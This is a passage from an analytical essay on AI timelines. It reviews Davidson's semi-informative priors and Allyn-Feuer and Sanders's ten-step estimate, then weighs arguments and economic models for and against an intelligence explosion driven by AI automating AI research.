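So Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because of what the same rule implies about 1956. If every value of p is equally likely, the average is one half, so the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly, as anyone could have known in 1956. Laplace's rule makes the 64 failures the only reason for doubt, though there were plenty of others before the first failure. Its forecast is still too high after 64 years because it started far too high.

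The early predictions also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. With two-year trials instead of one-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first decade drops from 91% to 83%, and with one-month trials it rises to 99%.

### Four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose the numbers. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is:

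1 / (N + n/v)

Here v is the number of "virtual successes", which I'll come to in a moment.

 Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1.

The first-trial probability roughly reflects how easy AGI looked before anyone tried to build it. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N gives a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. If each trial is one year, a forecaster who picks 1/300 expects an even chance of AGI within the first 299 years, and one who picks 1/100 expects it within the first 99.

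The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failure lowers the odds. Suppose the annual chance starts at 1/100 and fifty years go by without AGI. With 0.1 virtual successes the chance falls to 1/600, with one it falls to 1/150, and with ten it falls only to 1/105. Davidson thinks the chance falls too much with 0.1, since fifty failures aren't surprising when each year had only a 1% chance, and too little with ten. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. The choice matters little if the first-trial probability is low. At 1/300, going from 0.5 to 1 raises the forecast for 2036 from 3.6% to 4.2%.

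The start date determines how many failures count. Davidson mostly uses 1956 but also tries 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy a machine about as powerful as a human brain. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the later date raises the forecast only from 4.2% to 4.8%, but with 1/50 it raises the forecast from 12% to 19%. The later date excludes 44 years of failure, and those years lower the forecast more when the first-trial probability is higher.

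One could start counting failures in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then. Counting every year since then as a full trial cuts the forecast to about 0.2%, but it assumes that a year in the late Stone Age was as likely to produce AGI as 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. When Davidson weights the earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 trials, and the forecast at 1/300 is about 3%.

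That leaves the definition of a trial. A year in which ten people work on AI shouldn't count for as much as a year in which 100,000 do, so Davidson also tries a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. He takes this from an economic model of research:

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how much past progress helps or hinders later progress. If φ is below 1, as data on twentieth-century research suggest, each 1% increase in total research raises A by a fixed percentage. Davidson then assumes that equal percentage increases in A are equally likely to produce AGI.

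To set the chance per trial, he assumes that the calendar-year figures are right for a field that grows at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI research has grown at about 11% a year, so each year of it contains roughly two and a half times as many trials. The 64 failed years therefore count as about 160 trials and the next 16 as about 40. With a chance of 1/300, the probability of success in those 16 years is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%.

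Davidson's last definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Computing keeps getting cheaper and companies keep spending more on it, so many of these trials fit between 2020 and 2036, and his central estimate rises to 15%. Some of that estimate comes from speculative comparisons with biology. One version puts the chance of AGI at 50% by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs by age 30, about 10^24 operations. Another uses the total for all animal nervous systems over evolution, about 10^41. Davidson says he doesn't literally believe either.

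### Choosing a reference class

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson sets it by asking how often projects like AGI succeed. He tries four interpretations of "like AGI."

He most trusts the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, his conservative estimate is lower, at a 25% chance of success within 100 years, or a first-trial probability of 1/300. His optimistic estimate is a 50% chance within 50 years, or a first-trial probability of 1/50. He thinks a first-trial probability below 1/3000 is hard to defend, because it would mean only about a 3% chance of success after a century of sustained work.

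Technologies that transform work and society are much rarer. Davidson assumes that there have been two, which gives an upper limit of 1/130 on the annual chance of AGI arriving, since AGI can't be more likely to arrive in a given year than transformative technology of any kind. He gets another limit from what else scientists were trying to build in 2020. If about ten of those technologies would be transformative and each had a high annual chance of being developed, we should expect an implausible number of revolutions per decade. That suggests a limit of 1/100, or 1/300 on stricter assumptions.

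His best data concern mathematics. The research group AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of work. Davidson considers this the least relevant class, because proving a conjecture isn't much like building AGI. (The figure also describes human mathematicians, and after the results of 2026 it is probably no longer a good guide even to mathematics.)

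He combines these arguments by judgment rather than by formula and arrives at a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best estimate of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He calls each argument fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from any of the numbers by a factor of three or more.

A more basic objection is that a forecaster's view of feasibility affects which class she chooses, before she counts any failures. Reviewers of the report suggested comparing AGI with wild ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and traveling to the moon. Only the moon trip has been achieved, so a forecaster who puts AGI in that class will get a much lower probability. Davidson's favorite class has the word "feasible" in its description. He defends this choice on the grounds that most relevant experts think AGI is feasible in principle and that human beings are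 an example of general intelligence. Those are good reasons, but van Rooij and her colleagues accept that AGI is possible in principle and would still refuse to put it in that class.

### The calculation, with and without impossibility

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and 64 failed years, the annual chance of AGI has fallen from 1/300 to 1/364. The chance of sixteen more failures is:

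363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

So the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4.2%.

If we ignored the 64 failures, the chance of AGI in sixteen years would be 16/315, or 5.1%. The history of unsuccessful AI research lowers this forecast by less than one percentage point, whereas under Laplace's rule it lowers the forecast from 94% to 20%.

Davidson argues that researchers' long failure to build AGI is a good reason to reject very high forecasts but does little to justify very low ones. Anyone who cites that failure to give AGI a chance of less than about 5% by 2036 must have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

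So far, the formula implies that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying, which amounts to setting q at 1. Davidson relaxes this by putting some initial weight on AGI being impossible. Suppose that weight is 20%, so AGI is impossible in 20 of 100 equally likely futures and possible in the other 80. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of 64 years passing without AGI when it is possible is 299/363, or 82%. About 66 of those 80 futures are therefore still without AGI in 2020, along with all 20 in which it is impossible. The weight on impossibility is now 20/86, or 23%. Multiplying the 2036 forecast by the remaining 77% lowers it from 4.2% to 3.2%.

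A more optimistic forecaster, who started at 1/50, gave 64 failures in a row only a 43% chance (49/113), so 35 of her 80 futures where AGI is possible remain. Her probability that AGI is impossible rises to 20/55, or 37%, and her forecast falls from 12% to 7.9%.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, no weight on impossibility | AGI by 2036, 20% initial weight | Weight on impossibility in 2020 |
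|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

Optimists have to update most because past failure is stronger evidence for them that AGI is impossible. Failure was certain if AGI is impossible, and the people who expected success soonest thought failure least likely if AGI is possible. In the last row, this reverses the order. A forecaster who thought in 1956 that AGI, if possible, had a one in ten chance of arriving each year should now give it a lower chance of arriving by 2036 than a forecaster who thought the yearly chance was one in fifty.

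Davidson finds a jump from 20% to 67% implausible and takes it as a strong reason to avoid first-trial probabilities above 1/20. That seems fair, though it means he chooses his inputs partly by looking at the results they produce, as he says himself.

### From 1% to 18%

For his final estimates, Davidson combines the three definitions of a trial with some chance that AGI is impossible. He sets the initial weight on each by intuition, then adjusts the weights according to how well each one predicted that there would be no AGI by 2020.

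| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | mostly 1956 | mostly 2000 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on impossibility | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

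The low and high cases are fairly extreme because the low case combines several cautious choices and the high case combines several bold ones. Although the central case starts with only a 10% probability that AGI is impossible, it gives AGI just a 20% chance of being developed by 2100.

The central case also assumes that spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion by 2036 and then stays there. When Davidson wrote, the largest run was for OpenAI's GPT-3, at about $4.6 million. The $1 billion ceiling now looks low, because spending got close to it about a decade early. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. Companies rarely publish exact figures, so the date when a single run first passed the ceiling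 is uncertain.

This error has only a small effect on the overall forecast. Davidson also tried $100 million and $100 billion, which gave compute-based forecasts for 2036 of 11% and 20%. Because compute has a weight of only 30% in the central case, even $100 billion would add roughly two percentage points to the 8%. By contrast, raising the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/100 more than doubles the calendar-year forecast.

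In 2021 anyone who followed AI could see that AGI wasn't going to arrive within a few years, but the woman in isolation couldn't know this. Davidson therefore also calculates the forecast assuming no AGI by the end of 2025, which lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. The estimate falls because five of the sixteen years have gone, and five more years of failure slightly reduce the probability of AGI in each remaining year.

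That date has now passed, but 4.6% would be a strange forecast to make in December 2026 because it leaves out everything AI systems have learned to do. By Bayes' rule, moving from 4.6% to 50% takes evidence about 21 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. The required ratio is between 4 and 5 when starting from 18%, and 99 when starting from 1%.

### Is there such a thing as a first trial?

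Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the model, gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%. But 4% is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036, and a first-trial probability of 4% would produce a forecast of about 15%. The mistake is understandable because nobody can identify the event that a first-trial probability describes.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the guide, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, thinks this problem is fatal. The commenter doubts that the idea of a clear-cut "first trial" makes sense, let alone that such a trial can be given a probability that bears on all later ones. In the commenter's example, thousands of inventors working for centuries in ancient Greece wouldn't have made an electric light bulb. The chance stayed near zero until people understood electricity and had suitable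 materials, and then success became almost inevitable.

Another commenter replies that Edison did work by trial and error, testing thousands of plant fibers, each as likely to work as the next. But Edison came at the very end of the invention's history, as the critic points out, and Davidson's trials are supposed to cover all of it.

Davidson agrees with a closely related objection, that AI research isn't a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success, and responds to it in his report. A forecaster who thinks the first ten years were hopeless can start the count in 1966, although Davidson admits that the real chance would have risen gradually. He also builds versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so the chance starts near zero, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. If these versions give the same chance of AGI in the first 100 years as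 the simple one, their annual chances after a few decades are within a factor of two of the simple version's. Requiring two achievements raises the 4.2% to 5.4%.

His most general answer is that we can ignore trials and treat the model as a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take. The first-trial probability then only sets the height of the curve, and a forecaster can choose it by asking how likely success is within 50 or 100 years.

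This answers the complaint about meaning, because people can have sensible opinions about a century of research without being able to say when the first trial took place. It doesn't answer the light bulb objection, because someone who knew in 1700 that nobody understood electricity had a good reason to expect no light bulbs that decade, and Davidson deliberately excludes such knowledge. He grants that his framework couldn't express a belief that AGI will probably come between 2050 and 2070 but not before or after.

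Davidson's versions with several achievements agree with the simple one only because the woman in isolation doesn't know how many achievements remain, and there may be just one. In an appendix, he calculates the chance of AGI if she learns that more than one remains. He gives each remaining achievement a 20% chance by 2036, the generous figure from Laplace's rule, and assumes that they are independent. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4% if two remain and 0.8% if three remain, though with three it still reaches 22% by 2120.

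### Ten steps to 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists the remaining requirements for transformative AGI, an approach that Davidson avoids. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%.

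Both men agree with the judges that AGI is possible and even likely in the long run, and they say they are investing their careers in AI. They doubt that AI will meet their demanding definition of "transformative AGI" by 2043. It must be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they put at $25 an hour, and it must already be in use on a large scale by that year. Since much valuable work is physical, it also needs robots.

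Each probability in their list assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| They massively expand production of chips and power | 46% |
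| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The total would be small even without the five possible derailments. The chance of avoiding all five is put at 38%, and raising it to 100% would bring the total to only 1.1%.

The running cost matters most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain performs between 10^20 and 10^21 operations a second, and they think it 80% likely that AGI will need within a factor of 10,000 of that. They also estimate that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and they expect hardware to improve by at most a factor of 100 within 15 years.

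Davidson's biological comparisons use a different estimate for the brain, 10^15 operations a second, from his colleague Joe Carlsmith. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100,000, which is as large as the entire hardware improvement that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think is needed. A reader who trusts Carlsmith's estimate should assign this step a probability far above 16%.

The estimate also depends heavily on how AGI is defined. If the definition covers only cognitive tasks, regardless of the system's cost or the number of copies, the steps for running cost, robots and mass production drop out. The probabilities of the remaining seven steps multiply to about 9%, more than twenty times the headline figure. This is a rough calculation, because the later probabilities were conditional on the steps removed here. But it brings Allyn-Feuer and Sanders close to the low end of the judges'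 range, and suggests that much of their disagreement with people who expect AGI soon is about what counts as AGI.

### Correlated steps and other routes

A long chain like this one can be valid even when its steps are correlated, though critics often complain about the correlation. The chance of A and B is always the chance of A times the chance of B given A. The estimate goes wrong when people say they are estimating the chance of B given A but actually estimate the chance of B.

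An invented example shows how large the error can get. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, each of five technical steps has an 80% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 20% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance on average, and multiplying the five averages gives a 3% chance that all the steps succeed. The correct figure is half of 0.8^5 plus half of 0.2^5, or 16%. Each success is evidence that AI is easy to build, so the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded, should rise from 50% for the first to 68% for the second and nearly 80% for the last.

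Nate Silver made this mistake in August 2015, when he listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each and got 2%. Trump won the nomination. Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the beginning, so his odds at the fourth should have been better than even.

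The technical probabilities in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list are 60%, 40%, 16%, 60% and 46%, with no upward trend. They don't have to rise, since the later steps may be harder. But from the third step on, the estimates assume that we already have AGI algorithms and machines that learn faster than people, and such machines could presumably help design chips and robots.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they defend theirs by arguing that many of their conditional estimates differ a lot from their unconditional ones. They assume that in a world on track for AGI, companies build chip factories and power plants far faster than today and chips are much cheaper. They also assume a greater risk of war and regulation in that world, because a government that sees a rival about to get AGI may lash out. They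 doubt that AI can do much to improve hardware quickly, since the energy efficiency of chips is running into known limits of semiconductor physics.

So they have considered the correlations, some of which lower the total. The remaining dispute is whether their adjustments are big enough, and small errors in the same direction compound quickly. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%, and raising that to 79% would raise the total from 0.4% to about 10%.

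Multiplying the steps also assumes that there is no way around any of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they kept the steps generic, so that the list doesn't depend on a particular algorithm or design. They acknowledge one specific assumption, that AGI by 2043 will run on ordinary transistors from expensive factories, which is hard to dispute. The step about learning seems less secure. Many human skills take years of practice with feedback, and they argue that an AGI would need new techniques to learn them faster. But a machine has to learn a skill only once, because its owner can then copy the trained system as often as the hardware allows. Even slow learning might therefore be good enough for skills that take five or ten years.

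### The steps in late 2026

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of inventing the algorithms at 60%, writing that "No one knows how to do it". That estimate looks low after a year in which AI systems settled famous problems in mathematics, though Legg and his colleagues still see failures at basic tasks. The evidence on learning is mixed. Models improve quickly where a computer can check their answers, but LeCun's complaint that a teenager learns to drive in hours still applies.

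The cost step has changed most. An Nvidia H100, a leading data-center chip in 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second and has rented for a few dollars an hour, so $25 an hour buys about 10^16 operations a second. That is at least 10,000 times less than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for the brain. Yet models that companies run on such chips, usually for less than $25 an hour, already do a good deal of skilled programming and mathematics. This is evidence against AGI needing anything close to 10^20 operations a second, though it doesn't prove that every kind of human work will be as cheap.

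Money for chips and power has also been easier to find than they feared. They thought the largest investments would be nearly impossible while returns were uncertain, but investors have since committed hundreds of billions of dollars despite that uncertainty. There is less reason to revise the figure for robots. By their own reasoning, the chances of getting past regulation and war should fall as AGI gets closer.

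Suppose a forecaster gives 85% for algorithms, 60% for learning, 50% for running costs, and 60% for chips and power, and leaves robots at 60%. She also lowers the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation and by war from 70% to 60% each. The combined probability is 2.5%, about six times the original, or 4.2% if she drops the robot requirement. To get a much higher figure, she would have to believe that the early steps make the later ones much easier, which depends on how far AI can speed up the remaining research and construction.

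## The theoretical case for and against an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's 1965 argument that AI will speed up its own development is only a few lines long. Broken into steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
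4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The last step in Good's argument is weak because each machine could design a better one without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose people build a machine that scores 100 on some scale of intelligence. It designs one that scores 150, which designs one that scores 175, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. Every machine improves on the last, as Good expected, but none reaches 200. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in economic terms that an explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or if the work has to wait for something other than intelligence.

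In his 2010 version, Chalmers tries to close this gap. He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Soon after" means within decades, and he makes his usual exception in every line for wars, bans and other defeaters. His emulation and evolution arguments support the first premise. For the second, he argues that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend, for instance with faster chips or better training, and that extending it a little will produce AI+.

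The third premise introduces the explosion. It depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a thousandfold in about 73 generations. The thesis is false in the series that stalls below 200, because a machine 50% more intelligent than its predecessor designs a successor only 17% more intelligent than itself.

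Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is that small differences in ability between people seem to make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while the average person of his day invented nothing important. But Turing worked at the start of the field, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. We can't infer from one comparison in that period what would happen after seventy rounds of improvement, so the thesis is mostly a prior about returns to intelligence.

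### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt that they would then improve as fast as an intelligence explosion requires.

Thorstad begins with the speed of growth that the hypothesis predicts. Even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and most people who predict an explosion expect faster growth than that. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks that extraordinary claims like this, which he defines as claims with a low prior probability, need extraordinary evidence.

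How low that prior should be depends on the reference class. Few technologies have improved at an accelerating rate for long. But world output grew very slowly for thousands of years and then faster and faster, so acceleration may seem quite normal to anyone who starts from that record. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a curve to twelve thousand years of output, and that curve, too, reached infinity within decades.

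Thorstad gives a good counterexample to forecasts based on curves of that kind. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to past estimates of world population and predicted that the population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and the world has a little over eight billion people.

Much more data supports his objection that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Computer chips kept doubling in power about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry put far more people and money into research as research productivity fell eighteenfold.

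He also argues that progress can go only as fast as its slowest essential part, and that physical limits will slow it down because the parts of a chip can't shrink much further.

Lastly, he doubts that better hardware produces proportionally more intelligence. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would be 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972. Instead, exponential gains in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction.

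This objection depends on the choice of units. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and every 400 extra points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. The objection is also about hardware, while most current arguments for an explosion are about better software running on the same hardware.

Thorstad replies that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design things. Thorstad also finds that many of Bostrom's examples only describe what rapid improvement would look like, which is no evidence that it will happen.

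*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other philosophical critics, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and defends the weak version as much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety. One reason to take weaker versions seriously is that a great many human-level AI researchers could matter as much as a single superhuman one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many a company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and models have used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a human researcher a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of people leading AI companies employ. Allowing for uncertainty, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million.

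This assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. It also doesn't answer the objection that ideas get harder to find, because 20 million researchers could quickly use up the accessible ideas and then slow down. Whether they would depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how fast the workforce grows.

### The condition for acceleration

Economists' standard formula for research, a simpler form of which Davidson used to count trials, makes this comparison. Let S be the level of software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed set of chips. Its growth rate is:

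g = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

R is research effort and a is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace of progress, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth from the same effort halves each time the software doubles in quality.

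When people do the research, R is however many of them the companies hire, and g falls as S rises unless they keep hiring. When AI does the research, R rises by itself. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R = kS for some constant k. Putting this into the formula gives:

g = a × k^λ × S^(λ − β)

Growth now speeds up as the software improves only if λ is larger than β, which researchers usually write as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Each time S doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long.

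Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10.1 years |

With λ = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take less than four years in total, which is where predictions of infinite intelligence at a definite date come from. Those predictions are not credible. As Chan and colleagues point out, r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how far off those limits are.

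If the ratio is below 1, progress slows but does not stop. With λ = 0.8, for example, there is no explosion, but the software still becomes a thousand times better in about ten years with no additional researchers.

Under the formula, the eighteenfold fall in research productivity in Thorstad's data is compatible with an r far above 1. When growth is steady, the gains from extra effort must exactly cancel the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Chips doubled in power about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. By this rough calculation, r for chips was about 5.

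So falling productivity is compatible with an explosion, provided that it falls slowly enough. Chip research still never exploded, because a better chip doesn't hire more engineers or build a factory. (The figure also counts spending on equipment as well as on people, which makes r look higher than it would if only the number of researchers had grown.)

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the formula makes runaway growth look too easy because it treats the loop as continuous, when each generation of AI takes time to design, train and deploy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time each loop takes rapidly shrinks toward zero. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more.

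Progress could still be very fast. If each generation took three months and squared the level of software, from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256, the level would grow faster than any exponential but stay finite at every date. Ord considers this kind of growth a neglected possibility. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that self-improvement probably won't set off an explosion, though he still finds one credible.

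### Estimates of the ratio

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers what happens if AI automates all AI research while hardware stays fixed. They compared how fast software had improved in several areas with how fast research effort had grown, and estimated that r is between 1 and 4. They concluded that an explosion driven by software alone was plausible.

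Later estimates are mostly a bit lower. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) presents a fuller model with a central value of 1.2. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applies the standard formula to separate fields of AI research. An earlier study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho looked at chess programs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these figures and adds one based on the computing power needed to run a model rather than train it.

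| Estimate | Based on | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

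Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. This empirical evidence makes it hard to be confident either that an explosion will follow full automation or that it won't.

Chan and colleagues show how quickly progress would accelerate if the central estimates were right. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results over three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now within about a year and a half.

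That timetable is less certain than the claim that r exceeds 1. Progress accelerates if the ratio of λ to β is above 1, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between them. A λ of 1.4 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas economists generally assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the ratio is nearly the same, but progress takes about 2.6 years to become ten times as fast.

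The estimates also have weaknesses that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out useful ideas from neighboring fields. The recent data also all come from years in which companies were buying far more computing power. Some software improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), only help at large scale, so part of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips. If so, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. On the other hand, most estimates ignore progress made after a model's main training, and including it would raise r. A forecaster who uses any of these numbers to predict an explosion also has to rely on a prior that r will stay about the same when research effort is growing many times faster than it ever has.

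Tadepalli rejects the simplifying assumption, shared by all the other estimates, that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The standard formula implies that some number of first-year computer science students could together outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. He splits research into many tasks and distinguishes capability, the share of tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does per chip on those tasks.

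An intelligence explosion requires both AI capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. Each condition has its own ratio, which must be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

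When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input distributions to cover the published evidence and the model leaves out some bottlenecks. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

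In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion can happen before AI takes over all of AI research, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues also consider partial automation. In their rough calibration, progress sustains its own acceleration only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, raises research effort by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has recently raised it by about 9%, and that this figure is rising.

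### The compute objection

AI researchers need computing power, or compute, to run experiments, and an explosion driven by software alone would multiply the researchers without multiplying the chips. Economists would ask how easily one can replace the other. If compute K and labor L have equal weight, research effort is:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor can replace compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough skilled people can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, like drivers and trucks.

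If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and the formula simplifies to R = 2/(1/K + 1/L). With one unit each of compute and researchers, R = 1. If compute stays fixed, ten times as many researchers raise R to 1.82, a thousand times as many raise it to 1.998, and no number can raise it above 2. As R approaches that limit, it almost stops growing, but ideas keep getting harder to find, so g falls.

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson considers ρ = −0.2, or σ of about 0.83. At that value, unlimited researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The explosion would still reach a limit, but even a temporary thirtyfold speed-up would be a major change for the people living through it.

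Davidson quotes a post from the research group Epoch AI, which admitted that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly compute and labor complement each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to produce one. They first worked out what an explosion would require in each case:

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labor's weight must exceed β. With equal weights, the example of λ = 1.2 and β = 1 now fails, because 0.6 is less than 1.
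- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI, so Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

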